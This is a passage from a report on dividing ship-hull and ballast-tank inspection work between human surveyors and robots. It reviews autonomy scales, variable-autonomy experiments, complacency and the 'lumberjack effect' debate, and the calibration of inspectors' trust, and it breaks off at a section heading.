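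Offshore inspection offers a closer comparison, since people there already judge structures from underwater vehicles' video. *Study of advantages and disadvantages of shore based ROV operations* (2025), published by Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator, examines the effects of moving the control room from the vessel to land. The move changes how people work together and what they know about conditions on site. Delays and lost data can also affect the images engineers use to judge the structure. According to the study, strong involvement of pilots and inspectors is essential. The BUGWRIGHT2 interviewees similarly stressed the importance of testing with users at the right time.

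Engineers have begun to design systems that let operators intervene. *Shared Autonomy through LLMs and Reinforcement Learning for Applications to Ship Hull* (2025) proposes a system with three layers. The operator types or speaks an instruction in ordinary language, and a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots, interprets it. A mission manager turns the instruction into a structured plan that a person can read, and the robots carry out the plan using behaviour learned by trial and error in training. The operator can inspect and influence each layer. A surveyor could therefore do more than stop the robot, for example by finding out which step of the plan took it past a suspicious weld. However, the surveyor would also have more to understand and monitor, and the LLM could misinterpret an instruction that a human pilot would have understood.

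### From opinions to behaviour

Most of the BUGWRIGHT2 interviewees' answers concerned robots they expected to work with in future. These answers are good evidence of people's concerns and of what they would require from a system, but weak evidence of what they would do. For example, a surveyor who insists on the right to interrupt a robot may use it constantly on the first ship but hardly ever after dozens of uneventful missions.

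The project planned to study behaviour as well as opinion. The CORDIS catalogue describes a human factors report that was to combine surveys, measures of mental workload (including activity in the front of the brain) and VR tests of whether users lose track of what the robots are doing. The catalogue also lists field observations, an evaluation by end users and a two-page paper on early feedback about a draft VR interface. These descriptions don't show how many working surveyors took part or whether there was a control group.

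Schroepfer and colleagues wrote in 2023 that repeated briefings and debriefings had led to "more calibrated trust levels" in the project. They reported no measurements of trust or of the robots' reliability. Without both, readers cannot tell whether people's trust had come to match the robots' abilities more closely or whether the team had only come to agree with one another.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a controlled experiment on how a robot's level of autonomy affects working surveyors' trust, reliance and defect detection. The small ROBINS trial in Genoa came closest to a test of performance, but it did not vary the autonomy. A suitable experiment would have several surveyors inspect the same structure, with defects that the researchers had placed or measured beforehand. Some surveyors would direct the robot, and others would supervise it while it chose its own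 path. The researchers would record the defects each surveyor found, the false alarms, when the surveyor overruled the robot, and whether each of those decisions was right. They would also need to let the robot fail occasionally without warning, because a surveyor who overtrusts a robot behaves much like one who trusts it correctly until the robot fails.

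## How can an inspection be divided between person and machine?

The people interviewed for BUGWRIGHT2 wanted robots to do more of some tasks and less of others. To act on these preferences, a designer has to split an inspection into tasks and decide what the machine may do alone in each. Engineers describe such decisions with scales, the best known of which comes from work on underwater vehicles.

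### From one ladder to four kinds of task

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles, especially their sensors and mechanical arms. They paid particular attention to supervisory control, in which a computer runs the machine for short periods while a person monitors it, gives it new instructions and sometimes takes over. Their scale has ten levels, which in the wording usually reprinted today run roughly as follows:

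- **1:** The person does everything.
- **2 to 4:** The computer offers all the options (2), a short list (3) or a single suggestion (4).
- **5:** The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
- **6:** The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
- **7 to 9:** The computer acts and informs the person afterwards: always (7), only if asked (8), or only if it determines that it should (9).
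- **10:** The computer acts alone and ignores the person.

Suppose a drone in a ballast tank detects a stain on a bracket and could fly closer. At level 5, it hovers until the surveyor agrees. At level 6, it flies in after, say, ten seconds unless the surveyor objects. Although the two levels are adjacent on the scale, only the level 6 drone goes ahead if the surveyor is looking at another screen.

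The scale works well for a single decision like this one, but an inspection also involves collecting and interpreting information. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguished four kinds of task, each with its own level of automation. In a tank, *acquiring information* includes filming the steel, and *analysing information* includes marking likely corrosion in the pictures. *Selecting a decision* could mean deciding whether to look at a mark more closely, and *acting* could mean flying there. A system may do nearly all the filming by itself but play no part in deciding what to do next.

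The model is meant to help designers choose levels of automation as well as describe them. Parasuraman and colleagues argue that automation changes what people do rather than simply replacing them, so a designer should first ask how a proposed level would affect the person's workload, awareness of the situation, vigilance and skills, and then consider the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision. By this reasoning, a designer could sensibly let a drone choose its own camera exposure but not let software pass a cracked bracket, even if both were equally reliable, because a badly exposed photograph can be retaken.

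Schiaretti and colleagues (2017) added that each technical subsystem of a vessel at sea needs its own autonomy rating. A hull inspection might use a crawler that drives itself along flat plating and a drone that a pilot flies by hand. The crawler's steering may also be far more autonomous than its thickness gauge. A surveyor would learn almost nothing about which parts to watch from a single "level 7" rating for the whole set.

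### What a level leaves out

Even giving every task and machine its own level of autonomy doesn't specify who may overrule whom. Two drones may both fly a planned route and report any detours afterwards, which puts them at level 7, but one lets the surveyor interrupt the flight and send the drone back to a suspicious weld, while the other accepts only an emergency stop.

The machine may also have the authority to override the person. If the surveyor asks for a closer view of a bracket and the collision-avoidance software blocks the move, the block should probably stand, since a crash could damage the drone or strand it in the tank. Somebody then has to record that the bracket was not examined.

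A ladder of autonomy levels is also misleading because more autonomy doesn't always mean less human control. When a drone holds its position automatically, the surveyor no longer has to ask the pilot to keep it steady. The surveyor can concentrate on where to point the camera, and so has more control over what they see.

It is even harder to tell from a level of autonomy how the person and the machine depend on each other. A crawler that measures thickness by itself may depend on a person to clean the plate first, and the surveyor who reads the results depends on the crawler to record where it took each measurement. If the recorded position is off by three frames, an accurate reading is attributed to the wrong plate. The crawler's level of autonomy is the same whether or not anyone can detect this error.

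Sheridan himself said in 2000, with some concern, that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. The levels are still a convenient shorthand, as long as the designer also writes down who can overrule whom and what the person and the machine need from each other.

### A ballast tank, task by task

The table below shows one of several reasonable ways to divide a hypothetical tank survey between person and machine. In this survey, a drone films the structure and a crawler measures the flat plating. The numbers refer to Sheridan and Verplank's scale and are approximate, since the scale was designed for decisions, not for tasks such as taking pictures.

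| Task | Possible level | What the person still does | Failure the person must catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing areas | 3: software proposes a list from the ship's type, age and earlier reports | The surveyor adds, removes and approves areas | A trouble spot that earlier reports don't mention |
| Flying the route | 7: the drone follows a mapped route and reports detours | The pilot watches and can stop or redirect it | A skipped bay, or a lost position that puts pictures on the wrong frame |
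| Taking images | 7: the drone sets distance and light, and retakes blurred pictures | The surveyor asks for other angles | A sharp picture of mud, glare or shadow instead of steel |
| Flagging defects | 4: software suggests marks | The surveyor accepts or rejects each mark and checks some unmarked images | A defect that the software did not mark |
| Measuring thickness | 5: the crawler measures at each point after approval | A technician prepares the surface, checks the gauge and repeats odd readings | A wrong reading that looks plausible |
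| Judging severity | 2: software sets out the possible grades beside past readings | The surveyor considers the cause, the location and the load | A small defect in a dangerous place |
| Deciding on the certificate | 1: no automation | The surveyor decides or asks for more evidence | A gap in the evidence that looks like a clean result |

Some of these failures are much easier to catch than others. A pilot who is watching will probably notice a drone that has stopped in front of a pipe. But if the drone misses a bay, the software has no picture of it to flag, and the report can look the same as if the steel there were sound, so the surveyor needs a map of the steel the drone covered to catch the gap.

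The level given for flagging defects also understates how much the software decides. Level 4 fits the images it marks, because a mark counts only if the surveyor accepts it. For the images it leaves unmarked, the software has in effect already decided that there is nothing to see. The surveyor learns about those decisions only by asking for the images, which is closer to level 8.

A surveyor who checks a random sample of the unmarked images can easily miss the defects that the detector missed. In the earlier example, the detector clears 933 images, two of which show a defect. A random sample of 100 has only about a 20% chance of including at least one of the two, and the real chance of finding one would be lower because a surveyor may not recognise a defect on sight. A better sample would concentrate on places where cracks are likely and a miss would be serious. Choosing those places would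 draw on the surveyor's knowledge of the structure, which the software may lack.

The division also depends on how many people are present. With a pilot, a technician and a surveyor, each can watch for different failures. When the surveyor also flies the drone, one person has to watch for most of them, even though the levels of autonomy in the table stay the same. The final decision belongs at level 1 for legal as well as practical reasons, because the rules make the surveyor responsible for it.

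### Who may change the level during a job

Levels of autonomy can stay the same or change during an inspection. With *fixed autonomy*, the team sets them beforehand. Everyone knows who is responsible for what, but the operator can't change the levels if dust fills the tank and the drone's navigation gets worse. With *human-switched autonomy*, the operator can take control or hand it back at any time, but has to notice that something is wrong, judge whether they or the drone would do better, and know enough about the situation to take over.

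With *system-switched autonomy*, the machine can also change the level. Researchers call it *mixed-initiative control* when both the person and the machine can do this. Letting the machine switch levels may help an operator who is too busy to notice a problem, but the operator then has to keep track of who is in control and why that changed. *Shared control* in the narrow sense differs from all of these because the machine continuously blends its commands with the person's. For example, a drone might slow down while its pilot pushes the stick towards a bulkhead. Because there is no handover, it can be hard to tell afterwards whether the person or the machine caused a movement.

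Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues (2016), in *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework*, tested human switching with a simulated ground robot. Participants drove it through a maze and back, using a camera view and a map. Each person did this in three ways: with a joystick only, by clicking on destinations and letting the robot drive itself, and with a button to switch between the two. The researchers made trouble for both partners. In one part of the maze they added noise to the robot's laser scanner, and in another they had the person compare pairs of rotated shapes on cards. The results come from 23 people:

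| Control | Mean time | Mean collisions | Perceived workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick only | 429.6 s | 2.43 | 47.8 |
| Autonomous driving | 483.9 s | 0.61 | 35.2 |
| Human-switched | 413.6 s | 0.57 | 41.4 |

Switching gave the best combination of speed and safety. It was only about 4% faster than the joystick, but it had far fewer collisions. Most of the joystick collisions happened during the card task, when people tried to steer and compare shapes at the same time. With the button, they could let the robot drive for a while. Participants found switching more demanding than autonomous driving, perhaps because they had to keep deciding who should drive. Many still preferred switching, which participants described as "more fun".

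The participants had trained until they could complete a practice course without collisions in each mode, so the result doesn't show that an untrained surveyor would switch well. Difficulties like the robot's also tend to show in how it drives, but a surveyor gets no such cue to take over when the software misses a crack.

In *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*, Chiou, McCabe and colleagues (2021) then let the robot switch levels of autonomy as well. Twenty people drove a simulated robot through a disaster area to a victim and back, five times each. For ten of them, only the person could switch levels, and for the other ten, the robot could too. The robot compared its progress towards the destination with the progress an ideal planner would predict, and changed the level when it fell too far behind. At every change, the operator heard an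 alarm like the one for a disconnected aircraft autopilot, then a synthetic voice naming the new mode, and saw a notice on the screen.

Both groups left the robot in autonomous mode more than three-quarters of the time. In the group where the robot could also switch modes, people who reported a better understanding between themselves and the robot switched modes themselves less often and finished sooner. Each group had ten people, and understanding wasn't randomly assigned, so this can't establish that understanding caused the better performance. Doing well may have made people feel that they understood the robot.

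The rule for switching would be a poor fit for ship inspection. A surveyor who holds a drone in front of a doubtful weld for two minutes makes no progress towards the next destination, so the system would register a problem and might take over just when the surveyor is doing the most useful work. A designer could instead measure, for example, how sharp the pictures are or how much of the planned steel the drone has covered. But these measures would not show whether the surveyor is finding the defects, which nobody knows during the inspection.

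### Steering an underwater vehicle from inside a headset

*Human Autonomy Teaming for ROV Shared Control*, by Xia, Zhou and colleagues, describes an experiment closer to ship inspection. The team built a virtual reality control system for a small remotely operated underwater vehicle (ROV). The operator wears a suit with 40 points of contact that imitate the feel of flowing water, and a headset that shows the current's direction and speed with arrows. The operator leans forward to move the vehicle forward and turns their head to turn it.

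The operator chooses between three modes. In human mode, the operator steers the vehicle with their body. In stable mode, the vehicle holds its position. In auto mode, it travels by itself to a point that the operator has picked on a small map or by pointing into the scene. While it travels, it still turns with the operator's head, so the operator controls the view and the vehicle works at two levels of autonomy at once.

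The researchers recruited 28 college students aged 20 to 32, three-quarters from engineering subjects. The students had to inspect a simulated pipeline on the seabed and return to the start as fast as possible, choosing a route to suit the current. Each student did this once under human control and once with the teaming system. The researchers ran the fully autonomous vehicle separately on the same task.

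The average time was 147.86 seconds with teaming, 180.09 seconds under human control and 210.12 seconds with full autonomy. Teaming took about 18% less time than human control and 30% less than full autonomy, and all the differences were statistically significant. The students also reported a lower workload, less fatigue and more confidence with teaming than when they steered alone, but about the same concentration.

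The comparison with full autonomy was uneven, because the autonomous vehicle followed a fixed route and could not adapt it to the current, which determined how fast the task could be done. A vehicle with a better route planner might have outperformed both teaming and human control. The comparison between teaming and human control is more informative, though practice may explain part of the difference. The researchers randomised the currents to limit learning, but they don't describe randomising the order of the two conditions.

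For a surveyor, the larger gap is that the participants did not have to find anything. The researchers measured the vehicle's time and path and asked people how they felt, but did not score hits, misses or false alarms. A faster trip along a pipeline leaves less time to look at each part of it, but could also free the operator to concentrate on the picture. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities, and its participants were students who did not have to decide whether a ship passed inspection.

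Letting operators take control at any time doesn't ensure that they do so when it helps. In the study by Xia and colleagues, some operators steered by hand when they were close enough to see the target, or flew straight over a hill that the vehicle was designed to go around, though neither route was noticeably shorter or faster. Xia and colleagues suspect that these operators did not understand what the vehicle was going to do, and conclude that the system should have explained its actions better.

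A surveyor may have a good reason to take over from the machine even when it seems unnecessary. For example, they might steer by hand near a bracket because the planned path shows only one side of it. If the designers judge such takeovers by time alone, they may eliminate a habit that helps the surveyor find cracks.

### One operator, two vehicles and a language model

In the University of Pisa's hull-inspection system, a language model interprets the operator's instructions and summarises feedback for the operator, while other parts of the system control the vehicles. Caissutti, Marinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Autonomy through LLMs and Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately limited the model's role because language models can generate false information and may lack current sensor data.

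The system's readable mission plan is meant to be a *behaviour tree*, which branches into small steps. One branch might send a vehicle to the next point, and another might make it surface if it loses contact. The tree was still in development, so the researchers set up the stages of the mission by hand. The operator's ability to correct a step therefore existed mostly as a design.

In the trial, a person steered the leading vehicle with a joystick, and a second vehicle followed it by itself. The follower had learned to stay in formation, keep a chosen point on the hull in view and avoid collisions. On the scales above, the leader's movement is at the bottom and the follower's is near the top, so no single level of autonomy would describe the pair.

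This saves the operator from giving the follower separate commands, but someone still has to notice if it drifts away or points its sensor at the wrong place. That task is easy to overlook, and the operator, who is the obvious person to do it, is already busy with the joystick. A mistake by the operator can also affect both vehicles, because the follower's movement depends on the leader's position.

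The researchers put one real vehicle in a lake and simulated the follower, the ship's hull and the communication between the vehicles, with ideal sensors and no currents. In the results they show, the follower kept its formation and its view of the chosen point, which is reasonable evidence that the idea can work under easy conditions. Around a real hull in a harbour, murky water and unreliable acoustic messages would make it much harder for the follower to locate the leader.

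Caissutti and colleagues also claim that the language interface reduces the operator's mental load, but they report no measurement of it and leave formal evaluation to later work. The claim is plausible for giving instructions, since typing a sentence is easier than programming a route. But the operator may also have to watch two vehicles and read a summary that could leave something out.

The researchers plan to measure how long the follower keeps the chosen point in view, how far it strays from its formation and how often it comes too close to something. These measures would test the follower's navigation well. To test the division of work, the researchers would also have to measure the operator's workload and count the defects the operator finds with one vehicle and with two.

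## Does a more autonomous system leave people less able to catch its failures?

In the Pisa trial, the person steering the lead vehicle was also the obvious person to notice if the follower drifted away. Researchers have long studied how well people notice such failures when a machine usually works. Most of the evidence comes from students, pilots, drivers and control-room crews who supervised a running system and sometimes had to take over from it.

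### The automation conundrum

Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies how operators keep track of a situation, uses the term *automation conundrum* for the idea that improving an automated system can make its supervisor less able to step in when it fails.

When a drone flying a mapped route through a ballast tank often stops or strays, its pilot watches it closely. Once its makers have fixed most of the faults, the pilot rarely sees a problem, so they come to rely on the drone and start doing paperwork during the flight. They then perceive and understand less of what is happening and are less able to anticipate what comes next, which is a loss of *situation awareness*. If the drone loses track of its position behind a deep frame, the pilot notices late, has to work out where it is and where it was heading, and may steer it the wrong way.

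Reliability and autonomy contribute in different ways to making people less able to catch failures. When a system is reliable, people learn that checking it is mostly a waste of time. Autonomy takes away choices that kept people informed because they had to make them. For example, a pilot who steers every turn knows which bay comes next without trying to remember it, but can lose that knowledge when the drone takes over the steering, even if the drone isn't especially reliable.

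The argument could fail at several points, for example if the pilot uses the spare attention to study the drone's pictures and ends up knowing more about the tank, or if a good display shows at a glance where the drone is.

### Complacency and competing tasks

In this research, *complacency* means checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained it mainly by how people divide their attention. It appears when people monitor automation while doing other tasks by hand. In a typical experiment, participants steer and manage fuel in a simple flight simulation while an automated system monitors the gauges. They miss more of the system's failures than participants who only have to watch the gauges. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that this happens to experts as well as novices, so a surveyor's experience may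 not prevent it.

A missed failure doesn't by itself prove complacency. Someone who checks a very reliable system as often as they should will still sometimes be looking elsewhere when it fails. To judge whether someone was complacent, a researcher has to know how often they should have checked, which depends on how often the system fails, how quickly a failure does harm and how important the other tasks are. A pilot who glances at a drone every two minutes may be checking often enough if the worst likely outcome is having to refly two minutes of the route.

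Many people supervise automation when they drive partly automated cars, and they may be tempted to do something else. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the automation was on. Some found that mental workload was at an unsuitable level, while others found it about the same as in manual driving.

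### What 18 experiments found

The *lumberjack effect* is the prediction that more automation improves performance while the automation works but worsens performance when it fails. The name comes from the saying that taller trees fall harder. The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise and defend in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). DOA stands for degree of automation, which is higher if a system does more of a given task or also does later tasks, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information.

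Few of the original experiments reported how large their effects were, so the researchers worked with rankings. Within each experiment, they ranked the versions of the system by degree of automation and then by how well people did with each, counting differences that were not statistically significant as ties. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau. Leaving ties aside, this is

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

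With three versions there are three pairs to compare. If performance improves at every step up in automation, τ is 1. If it gets worse at every step, τ is −1. If two pairs agree and one doesn't, τ is about 0.33. The researchers then averaged τ across the experiments:

| Measure | Experiments | Average τ with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
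| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The averages are all in the direction that the lumberjack effect predicts, but the evidence for the benefit is much stronger than the evidence for the harm. Of the 11 experiments that measured situation awareness, five found that it fell with more automation, four found no effect and two found that it rose. The tests were also one-sided, which means they could detect an effect only in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would double the p-value for performance after a breakdown from 0.03 to about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

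A shipowner also can't learn from these figures how much worse people get. An experiment in which people took 2% longer to recover could have the same τ as one in which they took twice as long, if both differences were statistically significant.

One of the clearest examples of the trade-off is an experiment by Li, Wickens and colleagues, in which people controlled a simulated robot arm in routine and abnormal scenarios. Of the experiments in the meta-analysis, it had the largest benefits for routine performance and workload, and also the largest loss of situation awareness.

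The harm seemed greatest when the automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds of system, the average τ was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. This may be because people remember a situation better when they have had to decide what to do about it. For a tank inspection, this would favour a drone that shows where it has and hasn't filmed but lets the pilot choose where to go next. However, the researchers looked for this pattern after they had the results, and it comes from at most six experiments.

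In the meta-analysis, performance after failure means how well people did a task by hand once the automation had broken down completely. A drone that skips a bay without reporting it fails differently, because it keeps flying and nobody knows they need to take over. The researchers counted unnoticed failures under situation awareness, where the experiments disagreed most.

### The evidence from nuclear control rooms

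Students were the participants in 14 of the 18 experiments, and only three used experts. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the predictions on licensed nuclear operating crews in a full-scale simulator. The crews carried out realistic procedures using a computer system with a manual version and three degrees of automation. Contrary to the lumberjack effect, their situation awareness rose with more automation. The expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure didn't appear.

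This is a serious challenge, since licensed crews in a realistic control room resemble working surveyors more than students at a simple simulation do. Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts went beyond one experiment. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, their 2018 talk subtitled "Four Studies on the Road to Disillusionment", listed a series of simulator studies going back to 1997. In a written debate with another researcher, they argued that complex technological systems differ from simple ones in kind rather than in degree, so researchers can't use results from simple tasks to predict how people will perform with complex systems.

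Wickens and colleagues replied with five objections, the main one being that the experiment tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the plant's pressure relief system didn't close, while the computer system that helped the crews kept working. A proper test, they argue, would have made the computer system break down or give wrong advice, since it's no surprise if a working aid helps people manage a fault in something else.

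The objection is sound, but it makes the experiment more relevant to one part of a surveyor's job, which is dealing with faults in the ship. A crack is such a fault, like the valve that failed in the plant. Jamieson and Skraaning's results give some reason to hope that an automated aid that works won't make surveyors worse at this. They are much weaker evidence of whether surveyors would notice the aid's own failures, such as a drone skipping a bay.

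Wickens and colleagues also criticise how the experiment measured situation awareness. It tested whether operators knew which readings were important at a given moment, but an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Likewise, a surveyor may know that bracket toes often crack but not whether the drone has filmed a particular one.

The other objections are that eight crews in each condition may have been too few to detect a real difference, that the experiment didn't measure routine performance, and that the crews' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect, since they felt more "out of the loop" with more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning reasonably gave more weight to measured performance, but an operator's feeling of having lost track may be an early sign of a problem that a small experiment can't detect.

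Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). They later argued in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) that researchers had caused confusion by defining automation failure too narrowly or too broadly, and used three aviation safety events to challenge the narrow definition. In *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, Cooke proposed studying failures across a whole system of several people and machines. That suits ship inspection, where a skipped bay may involve the route planner, the drone, the pilot who didn't see it happen and the surveyor who accepted the report. Wickens and colleagues agree that it is still an open question whether the lumberjack effect holds in complex real work.

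### One person and four drones

Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, tested people on a task that is closer to robot inspection. Participants supervised four simulated drones that flew themselves over a desert town, photographed people and objects, and reported them as friendly, neutral or enemy. The participants also had to find a route without enemies for a convoy. Each person completed four five-minute missions at different levels of autonomy:

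- **Manual:** The drones took the pictures, and the person identified what was in them.
- **Advice:** The drones also suggested an identification.
- **Consent:** The drones filled in the identification, and the person confirmed or changed it.
- **Veto:** The drones identified and confirmed everything, and the person could correct it afterwards.

In each mission, the drones flew past two targets without reporting them. At the three autonomy levels where they suggested or filled in identifications, they also mislabelled two others. Participants knew that the drones were about 90% reliable. They could look for missed targets in the live video and photograph them.

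| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload score | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| People who chose a wrong route, out of 41 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

People left the most wrong labels uncorrected under veto, although consent and veto look almost equally good in this table. They also found the fewest of the targets that the drones had missed, fewer even than under manual. They had more time to watch the video because they no longer had to confirm anything, but they didn't use it to find those targets. Rebensky and colleagues suggest that people became complacent under veto, and recommend consent for identifying targets.

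The missed targets are the closest this experiment comes to a skipped bay, because nothing in the drones' reports would draw attention to them. The evidence is still fairly weak. Each mission had only two missed targets, and the paper reports no statistical test of how many of them participants found. There were also too few wrong routes to rank the levels of autonomy. Most participants had little or no drone experience, and a five-minute mission can't show what happens after months of uneventful flights.

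The researchers also excluded six people whose trust ratings or number of manual pictures were far from the average. They measured distrust by how many manual pictures people took, so they may have removed some of the people who checked the drones most.

### Supervising real robots and remote ships

Human supervisors seem to do better when they can see that a robot is in trouble. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, sent teams of real ground robots through outdoor courses to find objects such as ropes, helmets and a mannequin. An expert operator could direct the robots in six half-hour missions, and the robots explored by themselves in another six. An operator reviewed the robots' detections in both cases.

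The teams found 90 of 96 objects with an operator in control and 81 when the robots worked alone. They also covered about 11% more ground with an operator, although coverage hardly differed on some courses. In one autonomous run, the robots couldn't get past a narrow passage, but the operator in the matching run got them through. Operators rarely steered by hand. For 70% of the mission time, they set tasks or priorities and the robots planned their own movements.

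Directing the robots may have taken attention away from the detections. Operators took an average of 1 minute 43 seconds to open a new detection when they were also in control, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds when they weren't. Once they had opened it, they took 1 minute 41 seconds instead of 31 seconds to submit it. But each operator did the autonomous run second, after seeing the course, and wasn't allowed to correct a wrong label or position in that run. Both differences could also explain the faster reviews. Only two people took part, each with about 100 earlier runs. The experiment shows what practised operators can do when they are actively in charge, but it doesn't test how someone would perform after an hour with nothing to do.

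People who supervise autonomous ships may lose trust mainly when the ship does something noticeable. In *Experimental trust dynamics modelling in supervised autonomous ship navigation in collision avoidance* (Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025), 26 people with varying maritime experience watched a simulated autonomous ship avoid another vessel. Their trust grew gradually during routine sailing, fell sharply when the ship chose and carried out its manoeuvre, and then partly recovered. They never took control, so the experiment can't show whether trust would have affected how well they did so. If surveyors react the same way, their trust could keep growing while a drone skips a bay, since a skipped bay doesn't look unusual.

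*Team cognition in remote maritime operations* (Josten, 2026) reviewed 51 publications on teams that work remotely at sea or do comparable jobs. Teams of people and machines tended to coordinate worse than teams of people alone, especially when something unexpected happened, because the machines didn't anticipate what their teammates would need. Time delays and limited data links can make this worse. Josten also reports that people often lose awareness because of fragmented communication and overloaded displays, which suggests that improving the display may do more to help a pilot catch failures than reminding them to concentrate.

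The review is more useful for surveying the field than for estimating the risk. Much of the evidence on human-machine teams comes from aviation, and Josten excluded studies of single operators, chose and coded the publications alone, and didn't combine the results into an overall effect. In some of the publications, systems that adapted their level of help to the operator reduced workload without reducing situation awareness, so more help from a machine doesn't always make people less aware.

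### Lost drones and skipped bays

A slow takeover is usually less dangerous in a ballast tank than in an aircraft or a nuclear plant. A drone that loses track of its position can often hover or land, and the pilot can fly that part of the route again. The ship stays where it is, so the main loss is time. The danger is greater if the drone drifts into a bulkhead or catches its cable, because someone may be tempted to enter the tank to retrieve it. Even a distracted pilot is likely to notice a fault that stops the drone or sets off an alarm.

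When a drone leaves a gap in coverage, it still completes its flight and no alarm sounds. People also get little chance to learn from such gaps. Suppose a drone skips a bay on one flight in 50, and surveyors notice half of these gaps. After 40 flights each, more than half of the surveyors would have supervised at least one flight with a gap, but about two-thirds would never have noticed one, and would have good reason, from their own experience, to think that the drone doesn't skip bays.

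The surveyor can check a map of the filmed steel after the flight instead of staying alert throughout. But if the software draws the map from the drone's own estimate of its position, any error in that estimate also goes into the map. If the estimate wrongly shows that the drone has moved on by one frame, the map may mark a bay as covered when the drone has filmed the previous one twice. The surveyor therefore needs a check that doesn't depend on the estimate, such as frame numbers or printed markers visible in the pictures. The map should also distinguish steel that the drone has filmed clearly from steel that was merely in view.

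The experts interviewed for BUGWRIGHT2 wanted to do other work while the robots inspected. Researchers have found complacency under this condition, so it would be risky to rely on someone who is busy with other work to notice a gap. Looking through pictures from the previous bay may be safer than unrelated paperwork because it keeps attention on the tank, but Robinson and colleagues' results suggest that even related tasks may compete for attention. The drone could also stop after each bay, show what it has filmed and wait for approval, much like the consent level in Rebensky and colleagues' experiment. This would take more time, and after enough uneventful bays people might approve without looking.

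Keeping the pilot at the controls doesn't solve the problem either, because people who fly by hand also skip places. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pilot skips 50 bays in 1,000 and notices half of them, leaving 25 unfilmed. An autonomous drone skips only 10, and its less attentive supervisor notices two, leaving eight unfilmed. The supervisor catches a much smaller share of the skipped bays, but more of the steel gets inspected. Nobody seems to have published real figures for ships.

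Even so, the eight bays could be more dangerous than the 25. A pilot will probably miss different bays each time, so a bay skipped at one survey is likely to be filmed at the next. A drone that reuses a mapped route may skip the same bay at every survey while a crack there keeps growing.

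## When is an inspector's trust in a system justified?

An inspector's trust in a system is justified only if it matches what the system can do on the steel being inspected and comes from evidence that would probably have looked different if the system were worse. A long run of good flights isn't enough by itself, because a drone can skip the same bay at every survey and still seem to have a perfect record.

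### Calibration, resolution and specificity

The usual account of how trust should match capability comes from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on trust in people and machines. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude that guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it. For example, a surveyor may trust a crawler completely but take six readings by hand because that is quicker than setting it up.

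People can trust automation too much or too little. Lee and See cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew didn't intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned, so the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. They also cite paper mills where operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

*Calibration* is how well trust corresponds to capability. *Resolution* is how much trust changes when capability changes. If murky water ruins an underwater vehicle's pictures but the surveyor's trust barely drops, resolution is poor. *Specificity* is how closely trust follows a particular part of the system or a particular moment. A surveyor with high functional specificity might trust a crawler's thickness gauge but not its positioning. One with high temporal specificity would trust the gauge less while the crawler drives over loose rust.

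Suppose, as an invented example, that a crawler's thickness readings are right 98% of the time on flat plate and 80% of the time near welds, and that 90% of its readings are on flat plate. It is then right 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 80% = 96.2% of the time overall:

| Per 1,000 readings | Readings | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat plate | 900 | 882 | 18 |
| Near welds | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 962 | 38 |

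An inspector who expects the crawler to be about 96% accurate everywhere is right on average, but undertrusts it by two percentage points on flat plate and overtrusts it by 16 near welds. Only a tenth of the readings are taken near welds, but they include more than half of the wrong ones. A technician who repeats the 100 readings taken near welds will recheck all 20 wrong ones there, compared with about four if they repeat 100 readings chosen at random.

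The average error rate can also lead to bad decisions about what to recheck. If a second reading by hand is always right, it is worth taking when the chance that the crawler was wrong, multiplied by the harm of accepting a wrong reading, is greater than the cost of the second reading. The harm has to be more than 50 times the cost on flat plate, but only more than five times near welds. If the harm is 20 times the cost, the technician should repeat only the readings near welds. An inspector who assumes an error rate of 3.8% everywhere would set the limit at about 26 times the cost and repeat nothing. If the harm were 30 times the cost, the same inspector would repeat all 1,000 readings, 900 of them unnecessarily.

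The overall figure also changes from ship to ship. If 30% of the readings were near welds, the same crawler would be right only 92.6% of the time. A surveyor who knew the two separate rates could apply them to another ship with similar steel, but one who knew only the overall figure would have no rate that carried over.

### The evidence behind trust

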